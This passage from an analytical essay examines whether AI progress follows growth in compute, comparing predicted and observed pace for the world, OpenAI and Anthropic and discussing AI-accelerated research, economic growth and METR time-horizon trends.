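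To fully offset the slowdown, AI would have to speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.1 if algorithms now improve threefold a year, or 1.7 if they improve sixfold. Anthropic's overall progress has already become about 1.9 times as fast, and METR attributes most of the increase to AI. But Anthropic's compute bill was growing about fourfold a year at the time.

Under Tadepalli's formula, AI would have to increase research labour about fourfold to make algorithmic progress 2.1 times as fast without extra compute, and then keep increasing it as ideas got harder to find. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulations that limit R&D compute, because so much of Anthropic's acceleration depended on it.

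Cotra now expects AI-led research to matter much more than spending trends alone would imply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that Anthropic has probably already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In its prospectus, Anthropic says only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. In that case, a plateau in investment around 2030 would come too late to make much difference. But the extrapolation is based on a period when compute was growing rapidly, so it doesn't show whether the acceleration would continue if that growth stopped.

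AI could also make the world economy grow faster, so that a constant share would buy more each year. In simulations by RAND, widespread use of AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to economic growth. Adding that to world growth of 3 per cent would raise growth in compute from 1.47-fold to 1.53-fold a year, and frontier training compute would grow at 26 per cent of today's pace instead of 24 per cent. If the world economy grew by 10 per cent a year, which Sevilla and Edelman think possible by 2035, the figure would be 28 per cent. To sustain fivefold growth in compute at a constant share, the world economy would have to grow 3.5-fold every year. Faster economic growth would therefore make up for little of the slowdown, unless AI transforms the economy on a scale that few forecasters expect.

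### Did progress follow compute from 2023 to 2026?

Recent history is a rough test of whether the pace of AI progress is proportional to growth in compute. After 2023, the computing power of new AI chips doubled half as often as before. If the two were proportional, the pace of progress would also have halved, but it nearly doubled.

Worldwide chip sales are a poor measure of what the leading labs used, so the table adds two tests based on individual companies.

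| Test | Change in yearly growth of compute | Predicted pace | Observed pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, after 2023 | 6× to 2.5× | 0.5 times | 1.9 times |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 3.3× to 2.3× | 0.7 times | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic, year to October 2026 | 5.9× to 7.1× | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |

Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's R&D compute and its models' time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, about 3.3-fold a year. In 2025, the company's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to $8 billion, which bought roughly 2.3 times as much compute because chips had also improved. Yet the time horizon of OpenAI's best models rose from 40 minutes with o1, in December 2024, to about six hours with GPT-5.2 a year later, doubling every 3.8 months.

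For Anthropic, the table compares growth in total compute from 2023 to 2025 with growth in R&D compute between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Spending grew 4.1-fold a year in the earlier period and 4.9-fold in the later one, and the table adds the improvement in compute per dollar to both. Anthropic paid high prices for some of its recent capacity, so the later figure is probably too high, which widens the gap between prediction and result.

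Delays could explain part of the mismatch. Labs need time to install chips, learn to use them and train models, so the chips bought in 2023 may have helped speed up progress in 2024. But in that case, the slower growth in chip sales since then should have begun to slow progress by 2026, when Anthropic's progress was still speeding up.

A better explanation is that labs learned to get more from their compute, first with reasoning models and then, at least at Anthropic, by using AI to speed up research. Neither change fits a model in which algorithmic progress depends only on the amount of compute used for experiments.

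The results also undermine the derivation by Whitfill and colleagues, which relied on time horizons growing at a constant rate. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, time horizons have doubled about every three and a half months since 2024, twice as fast as before. The ratio between growth in compute and growth in time horizons is therefore not fixed, and a new method can change it within a year or two.

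But compute was still at least doubling every year in all of these cases, so none of them shows what would happen at a constant share. A higher ratio would make progress faster at any given growth rate of compute, but progress could still slow sharply if that growth rate fell. If the ratio has doubled permanently, a constant share would lengthen the doubling time of time horizons from three and a half months to about 15 months, which is about half the speed of 2019 to 2025. If the extra gains from reasoning models run out, the ratio could return to its old level, and each doubling would take about 29 months.
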